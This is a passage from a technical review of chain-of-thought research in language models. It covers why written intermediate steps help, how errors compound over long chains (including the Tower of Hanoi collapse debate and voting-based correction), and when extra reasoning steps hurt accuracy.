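The chain can lose its advantage because an answer is wrong if either step fails. Suppose the model gets the telephone code wrong on 8 prompts and the doubling wrong on 6. If these are all different prompts, 14 answers are wrong, and the total grows as it would without a chain. If the 6 are among the 8, only 8 answers are wrong. Hahn and Goyal consider overlap more realistic, since both steps tend to fail on short prompts and succeed once the demonstrations have made the task clear. Their experimental results were close to the overlapping case.

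The theorem compares upper limits on the number of mistakes, and a smaller upper limit does not prove that a model will make fewer mistakes. It also concerns a predictor with unlimited data and capacity. Hahn and Goyal therefore trained transformers with 14 to 85 million weights on text about an invented world of 30 objects and, in the main set-up, 10 functions. They kept two particular functions from appearing in the same document. When the prompt called for a combination of these two, even the largest model failed to answer directly, but the smallest succeeded when the intermediate object was written first. Writing the intermediate objects also worked for combinations of three and four functions, which no model could solve directly.

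Writing the intermediate object after the answer helped the larger models somewhat, but less than a chain did. Under the Bayesian account, it may help because the extra object in each demonstration helps identify the task, even when the model cannot use it to compute the answer. When Hahn and Goyal asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a 2022 model, to combine operations on strings of letters, such as reversing and shifting them, it also gained more from steps before the answer than from steps after it. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that steps after the answer did little to improve arithmetic.

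Hahn and Goyal also trained models on text without the constructions that repeat an operation for different objects, and those models could not learn from demonstrations at all.

### Nearest neighbours

Theorems about ideal predictors do not establish whether gradient descent can produce a transformer that uses its prompt in this way. In *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought*, Wu and Cao (2026) prove that it can for one task. The prompt contains N points on a sphere, each labelled +1 or −1, and one unlabelled point. The correct answer is the majority label among the K labelled points nearest to it.

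Other researchers had already shown that a one-layer transformer can learn the case K = 1 without a chain, because softmax attention can concentrate on the closest match. Wu and Cao prove that for every odd K from 3 to N − 2, no choice of weights makes such a transformer work for all inputs, even when the distances are well separated.

The argument is easiest to follow for K = 3. One attention layer gives each point a voting weight that depends on its own distance and position in the prompt, but not on where the other points are. Let A, B and C be three points at increasing distances.

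1. Suppose A, B and C are the three nearest points. If B and C vote against A, they must win, so their weights together must exceed A's.
2. Leave these points where they are and move two others closer than A. Now A is the third nearest, while B and C should not count.
3. If the two closest points disagree, A decides the vote. It must win even if B and C both vote against it, so A's weight must exceed theirs together.

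The two requirements contradict each other, but the proof covers only a single layer. A deeper network could count how many points are closer than each candidate, which a shallow circuit with majority gates can do.

With a chain, the same one-layer model succeeds by finding one neighbour at a time. Each step adds the neighbour's label to a running total and marks the point as used. If the three nearest labels are +1, −1 and −1, the totals are 1, 0 and −1, and the answer is −1. The model scores each point by its similarity to the new point, which lies between −1 and 1, and subtracts about 2 from the score of every used point. This puts used points below all unused points, so the next step finds the next nearest neighbour.

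Wu and Cao also prove that gradient descent finds these weights when training covers only the first step, which is to find the nearest point and mark it. The model can then repeat that step as many times as needed for a given K. The models in the parity experiments learned from every correct step, but training on the first is enough here because all the steps are alike. In tests with 20 points, accuracy approached 100% for K = 1, 3 and 5. Models with the same architecture did much worse when trained to give the answer for K = 3 or 5 directly.

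The proof assumes random points spread evenly over the sphere, an average over all possible training data, and part of the attention layer fixed in advance at suitable values. In an experiment, the model learned that part too. A more basic limit is that the model does not infer the procedure of picking, marking and adding from examples. The prompt provides only the labelled points, and the procedure is in the weights.

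### What models take from a demonstration

Much the same may be true of language models on familiar tasks. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) gave text-davinci-002, a model from the same year, demonstrations with invalid reasoning. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid version calculates 42 − 32 = 10, then 10 + 35 = 45, and then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

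Wang and colleagues also shuffled the steps in some demonstrations and replaced them in others with steps about something else. They tested the prompts on GSM8K word problems and on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining two facts. The Bamboogle scores measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Demonstrations | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Bamboogle score |
|---|---|---|
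| Answers only | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid steps | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Steps out of order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Steps unrelated to the question | 11.0 | 23.9 |

When the steps in the demonstrations were invalid, the model kept 81% of its accuracy on GSM8K and 87% of its score on Bamboogle. Wang and colleagues summarise this as 80 to 90% of the performance, but the model could achieve part of that performance without any steps. Invalid steps preserved about three quarters of the gain over answer-only demonstrations on both tests.

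The model did not copy the faulty reasoning. When its answer was right, its own steps were almost always valid, and when its answer was wrong, it made the same kinds of error as after valid demonstrations. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned to reason about such questions in pretraining, and that the demonstrations mainly showed it what the output should look like. The steps in the demonstrations had to be relevant to the question and in a sensible order, but not necessarily correct.

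A strong prior would explain this in Bayesian terms. Correct solutions to word problems are common in text, while text that follows the invented faulty method hardly exists, so a few bad examples barely change the odds between the two methods. The experiment therefore shows little about whether a model can learn a method from demonstrations when it does not already have one. Validity still mattered, since faulty steps lowered the GSM8K score by nine percentage points.

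The content of the steps matters more when the question does not reveal the task. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 problems such as "Paris + Beijing", where the answer is the sum of the cities' longitudes, 118. Each prompt had ten demonstrations. GPT-4 solved 59.5% of 200 problems when the demonstrations included only the answers, 70.5% when they also included one city's longitude, and 81.5% when they included both longitudes.

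When the steps instead listed true but irrelevant facts about the cities' populations, accuracy fell to 2.5%. GPT-4 wrote similar facts about the new cities and often used them in its calculation. Adding both longitudes after the population facts brought accuracy back to 80%, so the irrelevant text did little harm once the useful steps were included.

An ideal Bayesian reasoner would have lost less accuracy, because the answers in the demonstrations still indicated that the task involved longitudes. GPT-4 seems to have given more weight to the steps shown than to how the answers related to the questions. It may also have had too little computation, since a model that writes populations in its chain has to find two longitudes and add them without writing them down.

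Every prompt ended by asking GPT-4 to explain its steps, even the prompt whose demonstrations showed none, so these figures do not compare chains with direct answers. In one failure with that prompt, the model wrote a chain about time zones, a reasonable but wrong guess at the rule. The 22-point gain from showing both longitudes therefore measures how much the demonstrated steps help a model identify the task. Zheng and colleagues did compare chains with direct answers on unstated rules, and direct answers were better on average.

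Planning problems test whether a model can infer a general procedure from its examples and apply it to different kinds of problems. Wu and Cao cite a 2024 study by Stechly and colleagues, who found that the gains from chain of thought in planning rely heavily on problem-specific demonstrations. This suggests that the models had not learned a procedure they could apply more widely. The theory from Hu and colleagues allows some mismatch between the question and the demonstrations, with a weaker guarantee, but only if the training text covers such combinations. The guarantee does not extend to larger or unfamiliar problems.

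The planning study and the tests with invalid steps used models that are several years old. Newer reasoning models write long chains of thought without any demonstrations. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell on longer lists of rotations, which suggests that a prompt stating the whole rule may still not be enough for these models.

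## How errors grow along a chain

A model that has found the right steps still has to carry out each one. Under three premises, a simple calculation suggests that long chains must fail, because even rare mistakes become almost certain over enough steps. Experiments contradict each premise in at least some cases.

### The independent-error argument

Suppose a chain has K steps and the model gets each one right with probability 1 − ε, whatever happened before. The probability that all the steps are right is

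(1 − ε)^K.

With an error rate of 1%, this is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and about 0.004% for 1,000.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps H at which the probability of success falls to s:

H = ln s / ln(1 − ε).

The chain length H that gives a model an even chance of success is about 69 steps at a 1% error rate per step and 693 steps at 0.1%. Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk to argue that models of this kind are doomed. Sinha and colleagues are more hopeful, because raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes the score on a test of single steps but makes the chain a model can complete ten times longer.

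The three premises are that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, that the model never corrects a mistake, and that one wrong step makes the final answer wrong.

Parity shows how the third premise can fail. At the 2% slip rate from the earlier five-bit example, a model that writes running parities for 100 bits makes no slips only 13% of the time. But slips can cancel each other, so its final answer is right 51% of the time. The formula's 13% is therefore wrong, although the model is still of little use, because 51% on a yes-or-no question is barely better than guessing.

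### Two kinds of risk

Zhang and colleagues let a step's error vary in size, rather than treating the step as simply right or wrong, and study how far an error of a given size can propagate. Their theory has two parts. An *answer map* assigns an answer to every question, and the model's map, f, may differ from the true map, g. A *chain rule* produces the next question from the original question and all the questions and answers so far.

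In their multiplication example, the chain rule turns 7 × 26 into the questions 7 × 2, 10 × 14, 7 × 6 and 140 + 42, and the last answer is 182. The 14 in the second question is the answer to the first. A question is *recoverable* if correct answers along the way lead to its correct answer, as they do here.

Now suppose the model computes 7 × 2 as 15 but does all other arithmetic correctly. It then computes 10 × 15 = 150, 7 × 6 = 42, and 150 + 42 = 192. The final addition is correct, but the answer is wrong because the 150 comes from the earlier error.

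To separate the two kinds of error, let Q_g be the final question that correct answers lead to, and Q_f the one that the model reaches by itself. Let ℓ(a, b) be the loss, or penalty, for answering a instead of b. For recoverable questions, the expected loss of the model's final answer is at most

E[ℓ(f(Q_g), g(Q_g))] + E[ℓ(f(Q_f), f(Q_g))].

The left-hand term is the oracle-trajectory risk, the expected error of the final answer when all earlier steps were correct. It is zero in the example because the model would answer 140 + 42 correctly. The right-hand term is the trajectory-mismatch risk, the expected error added because the model's own steps led it to a different final question. If the loss is the difference between two numbers, this term is 192 − 182 = 10 in the example.

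The inequality holds for any loss that satisfies the triangle inequality. It also implies that a chain must help when the sum of the two risks is smaller than the error of answering 7 × 26 directly. The oracle-trajectory risk can be small if the chain ends in a question of a kind that training covered, but using a chain adds the trajectory-mismatch risk.

### When small errors stay small

One might expect a nearly perfect model to pay a small price. Zhang and colleagues prove that it may not. A function is *stable* if a change in its input can change its output only in proportion, up to some constant. For any chain of two or more steps, they construct cases in which the model's answer to every possible question is as close to the truth as one likes and the oracle-trajectory risk is zero, yet the trajectory-mismatch risk is as large as the loss allows. It takes only one unstable part, even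 if the others are very stable:

- *The loss.* A grader who demands an exact match gives no credit for an answer that is off by a thousandth.
- *The chain rule.* Suppose the rule is to apply a discount if the total exceeds 100. A model that gets 100.01 instead of 99.99 follows the wrong branch from then on.
- *The model.* Its answers may jump between two almost identical questions. Since the model is close to the truth everywhere, the true answers must jump there too.

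If all three are stable, the risk has a limit. Let λ, φ and δ be the stability constants of the loss, the model and the chain rule, and let d be the largest distance between the model's answer and the true one on any question. The trajectory-mismatch risk is then at most

(λφδ/2) · α_K · d,

where α_K is the *amplification factor* for K steps. In the main regime, where φ is at least 1 or δ is at most 1, it comes from following one error forwards:

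1. Suppose the model's current question differs from the correct one by Δ.
2. Its answer can then differ by φΔ, which is the old error passed on, plus d, which is a new one.
3. The chain rule multiplies this by at most δ, so the next question differs by at most δ(φΔ + d).

The first question contains no error, because it depends only on the original question. After K − 1 rounds, the final question differs by at most δd · α_K, with

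α_K = 1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)^(K−2).

| φδ | α for 11 steps | α for 21 steps | Growth with the number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | Stays bounded |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | Linear |
| 1.5 | 113 | 6,649 | Exponential |

When φ is below 1 and δ is above 1, the product φδ no longer determines whether errors grow. A chain rule can copy an error from one question into the next, bypassing the model's answer, and the error then grows by a factor of δ instead of φδ. With φ = 0.4 and δ = 1.5, the product is only 0.6 and the sum above would stay below 2.5, but the true factor for 11 steps is 41.

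Zhang and colleagues prove that no smaller bound holds in general, because for every choice of the constants, some case reaches this bound. A typical chain may do much better than this worst case.

The theory also assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same question, whereas most models choose tokens partly at random. Zhang and colleagues expect randomness to complicate the proofs but not to change the basic conclusions. The theory also fixes the number of steps beforehand, and it takes the chain rule as given, so the model never has to work out what to ask next.

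The bound is of little use for tasks with exact answers. If any two different answers count as equally far apart, a model that errs on even one possible question has d = 1, so the bound on its error rate is at least 100%. How errors spread in these tasks has to be measured experimentally.

### Wrong chains with right answers

A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B decode seven-letter strings at all 25 shifts, using a chain that gives one letter per step. The correct answers ranged from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4 got every answer wrong at most of the shifts when it answered directly, and chains raised its average accuracy to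 32%. It was almost perfect when the same task used numbers instead of letters, so the arithmetic was not the obstacle.

The error rate varied between steps. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then recovered towards 25, which is the same as moving one place the other way. One would expect this pattern if the model decodes a letter through several small internal moves, each with some chance of error. Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, even though that shift would need the most moves. Internet forums use it to hide spoilers, so it is by far the most common shift in online text.

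Prabhakar and colleagues also compared the letters in GPT-4's chains with its final answers. Each row covers 100 strings.

| Shift and type of answer | Chain right, answer right | Chain right, answer wrong | Chain wrong, answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, common word | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4, nonsense | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| 13, common word | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13, nonsense | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

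For common words encoded with a shift of 13, 70 final answers were correct even though only 16 chains were. A chain that spells S, T, A, Z can still end in STAY, because STAY is much more probable than STAZ. This preference for probable words causes errors when the correct answer is improbable. With a shift of 4, GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly for 21 nonsense strings and then gave the wrong answer for 14 of them.

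A model can therefore reach the right answer after wrong steps, or a wrong answer after right ones. The written letters still mattered, because when GPT-4 had to write an asterisk in place of each one, its accuracy dropped to about the level of direct answering. But the study provides little evidence about how errors spread from step to step, because each letter can be decoded without the others. A running total is a better test.

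### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each. In each turn of a conversation, the user named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any errors came from execution.

The models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, answered directly in the main test. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a steady error rate of 1%, that would have taken 69 turns. Models updated the total less reliably as the conversation went on, even when earlier mistakes were not counted against later turns.

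Either the growing length of the text or the model's own mistakes in it could explain this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. A language model learns to continue text in the way it began, and a text full of errors makes another error more likely.

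Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have weakened the tendency to continue text in the way it began. Another possible reason is that the software removes the chains from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. The experiment altered only answers from earlier turns, so it does not show whether a reasoning model is also unaffected by a mistake in the chain it is still writing.

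In a second test, models had to add many numbers in a single turn, and the score was the most numbers a model could add with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, could add no more than six without a chain of thought. The last column below shows the error rate that would produce each result if errors were independent and never corrected.

| Reasoning model | Numbers added in one turn | Implied errors |
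|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These models may have made more errors than that and corrected some of them, since only the final sum was checked. Sinha and colleagues also point out that addition can in theory be done in parallel, so adding 2,176 numbers need not take 2,176 sequential steps.

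### The dispute over collapsing accuracy

Puzzles that require a full list of moves leave less room for error. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used this and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They examined 25 attempts per model at each size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens.

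Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. As the models neared this point, they wrote shorter chains, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models may face fundamental barriers to reasoning that generalises.

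The collapse looks more sudden than it is, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Independent errors at a constant rate would produce a similar picture:

| Disks | Moves | Success with 1% errors | Success with 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0 | 2% |

A model that makes ten times fewer errors gains only about three disks.

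Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised three objections to the original study. First, at about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for Tower of Hanoi solutions with only 12 or 13 disks. Some models also stopped earlier, remarking that the pattern continues. Second, in River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. This puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the original study counted every attempt as a failure. Third, when Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

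In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. Their main finding still holds without those puzzles. Most models failed River Crossing with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves. An eight-disk Tower of Hanoi solution takes only about 2,550 tokens at Lawsen's rate of tokens per move, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the token limit and suggests that models cut their answers short. Cutting an answer short could explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move near the start of the list.

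Random sampling of tokens was not the main cause either, since DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when it always picked the most probable token. It did slightly better with random sampling, at 18%.

The programs show that the models know the method, which is in many textbooks, but not that they can carry it out by hand for hundreds of moves. Including the method in the prompt made no difference, so the models appear to fail on the Tower of Hanoi in executing the method, as Sinha and colleagues also argue. Whether this is a failure of reasoning depends on whether reasoning includes following a known procedure without slips. Lawsen thinks it doesn't, while Shojaee and colleagues treat reliable execution as part of what they are testing.

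Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed the 31 moves of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong after about four moves in River Crossing. No plausible rate of random slips explains both results. Each next move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to determine, whereas River Crossing requires a search among several possible moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are also rare in training data.

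### A different curve

If each step had an independent probability ε of error, accuracy over K steps would be (1 − ε)^K. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts in all. They report that accuracy does not follow this formula and propose another.

Their idea is that attention always lets in a little irrelevant information. The resulting error has q independent components, each with a typical size proportional to the length of the task, c. The model gives a wrong answer once the combined error passes a threshold. For q = 2, the accuracy is

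1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where r is a noise rate. With r = 0.0001, this compares as follows with an independent-error curve that has the same value at c = 100:

| Length c | Accumulated noise | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

Accuracy stays high for longer and then drops more steeply, which could pass for a collapse of reasoning.

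One of the eight tasks was the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. Raju and Netrapalli numbered the disks at random, so that a memorised solution would not work, and supplied a simple rule for finding each move. Accuracy still fell as they asked for more moves, following their curve. They take this as evidence that the errors come from accumulated noise rather than a failure of reasoning.

A curve with two adjustable parameters can fit data that arose in other ways, so a good fit does not establish the cause. The fit was about as good under the assumption that noise grows more slowly with length. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, and worked again only when the prompt prescribed a single method. A change to the multiplication prompt gave better evidence for the role of attention. When instructed to turn each number into a polynomial, which labels every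 digit with its place, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

### Correcting each step

The easiest premise to remove is that nobody corrects mistakes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their system calls a language model separately for each move and gives it only the information needed for that move. It discards suspicious responses, such as those in the wrong format, and keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

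If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right one wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote picks the wrong move about once in 100 million moves, so the method solves the whole puzzle 99% of the time. Without voting, solving it would be practically impossible. Meyerson and colleagues did not need a reasoning model. But they relied on a program that divides the task into moves and passes the result of each to the next, so their success does not show that a model could do the same in one long chain.

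Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If p is 0.4 and k is 3, voting lowers accuracy from 40% to 23%. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps where this condition fails in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue pieces in a row must swap sides in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Although the prompt explained the best strategy, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few positions on larger boards wrong more than half the time, but hardly ever erred on most of the others. The hard positions also differed from model to model, so the puzzle alone does not determine where a model will fail.

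With 15 pieces of each colour, the puzzle takes 255 moves to solve, as many as the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. GPT-5.2 never solved it when generating one move at a time, even with voting. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model write eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, from both the current position and the previous one, and counted votes across these longer continuations. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in all 50 runs. With 17 pieces of each colour, the same method raised the success rate from 0% to 80%.

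A little context can therefore fix an error that repeated sampling cannot. When the first of the eight moves was right, GPT-5.2 usually got the rest right too, an example of self-conditioning helping the model.

Newer models still fail, though the point of failure has moved. GPT-5.2 ran at low reasoning effort in these tests, so its results may understate what it can do. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the puzzle tests to nine tasks and to models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It, too, links the sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to small errors that compound as each added disk doubles the length of the solution.

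## When further steps stop helping or do harm

A model can often keep reasoning after it has taken every step a task requires. Extra steps may refine the answer or catch a mistake, but beyond some point they can make the answer worse, which researchers call overthinking. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) calculates that point for a very simple model. Accuracy also often falls in language models as chains get longer, but this is partly because models write more when they are already having difficulty.

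### A model that refines an estimate

The task is linear regression. Each example has an input of D numbers and one output, which is the sum of those numbers after each is multiplied by its own weight. With weights 3 and 5, the input (1, 2) gives 13. A prompt contains L examples that share the same weights, written together as w, and the model has to work out w.

Takanami and Pehlevan use one layer of linear attention, which skips the softmax function and uses the attention scores as they are. The layer starts with the estimate ŵ₀ = 0. At each step, it compares the outputs its current estimate predicts with the true ones, corrects the estimate and adds the new one to the prompt:

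ŵₜ₊₁ = ŵₜ + (1/α) · A · S · (w − ŵₜ).

The matrix S summarises the inputs in the prompt. The model isn't given w, but it can compute S·w from the examples. Pretraining changes only the matrix A, which turns the mismatch into a correction. It uses M tasks and optimises the estimate after a single step, so the model runs longer chains only at test time.

Two ratios describe the data:

- α = L/D is the number of examples in the prompt per unknown weight.
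- τ = M/D is the number of pretraining tasks per unknown weight, or task diversity.

After t steps, the remaining error is

w − ŵₜ = (I − AS/α)ᵗ · w,

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. Every step multiplies the error by the same matrix. The error has D independent directions, much as a position on a map has north–south and east–west. If a step shrinks the error in some direction, further steps keep shrinking it. If the correction overshoots so far that the new error is larger than the old one, further steps keep enlarging it.

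Suppose there are 100 directions. Each step halves the error in 99 of them, but in the last it reverses the error's sign and makes it a fifth larger. If the average squared error starts at 1, it falls to 0.26 after one step and 0.045 after three. It then rises to 0.38 after ten steps and is above 1 after 13, which is worse than having no estimate. Pretraining measures the error only after the first step, when the fault barely shows.

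The amplification factor of Zhang and colleagues limits such growth in the worst case. Takanami and Pehlevan calculate the average error itself.

### Four regimes

In the calculation, D, L and M all grow towards infinity while α and τ stay fixed, so chance differences between data sets average out. When τ is above 1, the effect of a long chain depends on whether τ exceeds a critical diversity τ_c:

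| Regime | Condition | Effect of further steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential gain | α > 1 and τ > τ_c | The error falls to zero by a roughly constant factor per step |
| Polynomial gain | α > 1 and τ = τ_c | The error falls to zero in proportion to 1/√t |
| Saturation | α < 1 and τ > τ_c | The error levels off above zero |
| Overthinking | τ < τ_c | The error may fall at first but then grows |

Polynomial gain is slow, since halving the error takes four times as many steps. It occurs only on the exact boundary between two other regimes.

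If the pretraining examples contain no noise, the formula for τ_c reduces to

1 + (α + 3) / (α(α − 1)) for α above 1, and

2(1 + α) / (1 − α) for α below 1.

At α = 2, τ_c is 3.5. A model that has to infer 50 weights from 100 examples therefore needs more than about 175 pretraining tasks before long chains become safe. The table shows what happens at other values of α when τ is 8:

| Examples per weight (α) | Critical diversity (τ_c) | Long chains at τ = 8 |
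|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | Error levels off at 58% of its starting value |
| 0.8 | 18 | Error grows |
| 1.2 | 18.5 | Error grows |
| 2 | 3.5 | Error falls to zero |
| 4 | 1.6 | Error falls to zero |

Task diversity matters because each pretraining task supplies only D target numbers for fitting the D² entries of A, so τ is the number of target numbers per entry. When τ is small, A partly reflects quirks of the tasks it was fitted to, and repeated steps amplify those quirks.

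Long chains do worst near α = 1. Even with unlimited pretraining tasks, each step there multiplies the error by a factor between −1 and 1, depending on the direction, so even a small flaw in A can make the error grow. At α = 2 the range is narrower, from −0.94 to 0.94. More examples can therefore hurt. At τ = 8, raising α from 0.5 to 1.2 examples per weight makes a stable chain unstable, although the extra examples may help over the first few steps.

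At α = 2, adding noise to the pretraining examples with half the variance of the true outputs lowers τ_c from 3.5 to about 1.65. Training on noisy examples makes the model's corrections smaller, so they are less likely to overshoot.

When α is well above 1 and pretraining is good, each step reduces the error a lot. With unlimited noiseless tasks, each further step eventually multiplies the error by about 0.89 at α = 2 and by 0.36 at α = 9.

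### The error floor

With fewer examples than weights, the prompt says nothing about D − L of the directions. The matrix S is zero there, so no step makes any correction, however many steps follow. With unlimited pretraining tasks, the share of the squared error that remains is 1 − α. With noiseless but limited tasks, it is

(1 − α)(τ − 1) / (τ − 2).

At α = 0.5 and τ = 8, this gives 0.58 instead of 0.5. The extra error arises because an imperfect A moves some error from directions the examples cover into directions they don't cover, where nothing can remove it. In this regime, adding examples to the prompt helps more than lengthening the chain.

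### The best number of steps

In the overthinking regime, the error has a lowest point. Just below the boundary, after many steps, it is approximately

K · Λᵗ / √t,

where K is a constant and Λ is slightly above 1. The distance from the boundary, τ_c − τ, determines how fast Λᵗ grows. Write this growth as exp(k(τ_c − τ)t) for some constant k. At first, dividing by √t lowers the error faster than the exponential raises it. The two effects balance when k(τ_c − τ) = 1/(2t), so the best number of steps is

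t* = 1 / (2k(τ_c − τ)).

Halving the distance to the boundary doubles the best number of steps, t*. The error after t* steps is proportional to 1/√t*, so it falls by only 29%. This proportionality can hold only when α is above 1, because with fewer examples the error floor remains.

Better pretraining therefore makes longer chains useful well before the error gets close to zero. A developer who sees accuracy peak at some chain length cannot conclude that the task needs that many steps, because in this model different pretraining moves the peak or removes it.

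### Derivation, experiments and written steps

Takanami and Pehlevan say that their main derivation is not fully rigorous. It uses the cavity method from statistical physics, which works out how a large system responds when one example or task is left out, and it replaces some random quantities with their averages without a complete proof. The law for long chains also requires a mathematical condition that they have not proved. They do prove the decay rate with unlimited tasks, and their simulations agree closely with the formulas.

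They also trained two models, one with linear attention and one with softmax attention, in which training could change all the attention weights. Both had to infer 50 weights, using chains of up to 20 steps. Decay, saturation and overthinking all appeared, and overthinking was more common when there were few pretraining tasks. But the softmax model's error fell more gradually than the exponential law predicts. Takanami and Pehlevan suggest this is because softmax limits the size of each correction. The experiments support the division into regimes, but not the predicted decay rate for softmax attention.

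The theory gives a clear mechanism by which extra steps do harm, but its thresholds cannot be used to decide how many tokens a language model should write. Its steps are numerical estimates. The model uses each estimate to produce the next, as it would a written step, but the two have little else in common. Each estimate is a list of exact numbers produced by the same operation. Written steps consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a chain of them can change method, check a result or go back to an earlier point. Reasoning models are also trained to produce long chains, unlike the regression model.

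### Skills missing from the training data

Overthinking can also occur with unlimited pretraining. In *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025) study the same kind of regression model but let the inputs vary more in some directions than others. They compare each direction to a skill, and the variance in that direction to how strongly the training data represent the skill.

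When inputs vary little in some direction during training, that direction has only a weak effect on the outputs, so the model learns to correct errors in it by large amounts. If the test inputs vary much more in that direction, the corrections overshoot. In one experiment, the variances of ten directions were proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/10 in training but equal at test time. The variance of the weakest direction was about three times as large at test time as in training, so with very long prompts, the error in that direction would change sign and nearly double at each step.

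Longer chains increased the error in this experiment, both in the one-layer model and in a small GPT-2-style transformer with 9.5 million weights. The transformer had been trained with chains, so a lack of such training was not the only cause. Longer prompts also made the result worse, because they make the learned corrections fit the training data more closely, which hurts when the test data differ.

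When training and test inputs do match, extra steps can make up for shorter training prompts. Define the hardness H of a task as the total variance divided by the variance of the weakest direction. With n examples in each training prompt, k steps at test time and a long enough test prompt, the expected squared error is at most about

D · (1 + n/(1 + H))^(−2k).

For ten equally strong directions, H is 10. A model trained with 11 examples per prompt then has the same bound after two steps as a model trained with 33 examples per prompt has after one.

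Javanmard and colleagues attribute overthinking to a mismatch between training and test data, whereas Takanami and Pehlevan show that it can happen without a mismatch if the model was trained on too few tasks. Adding more tasks of the same kind would fix the shortage but not the mismatch, which would require tasks that cover the directions missing from the training data.

### Splitting one choice into several

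A different theory, in which each step is a choice among a few options instead of a numerical correction, also predicts a best chain length. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat a direct answer as one choice among N possibilities. They argue that the error of a choice among m options grows in proportion to m^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the input. A chain replaces the large choice with several smaller ones, whose numbers of options multiply to N and whose errors add up.

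Take d = 4 and 10,000 possible answers, and set the error of a direct answer to 100:

| Steps | Options at each step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
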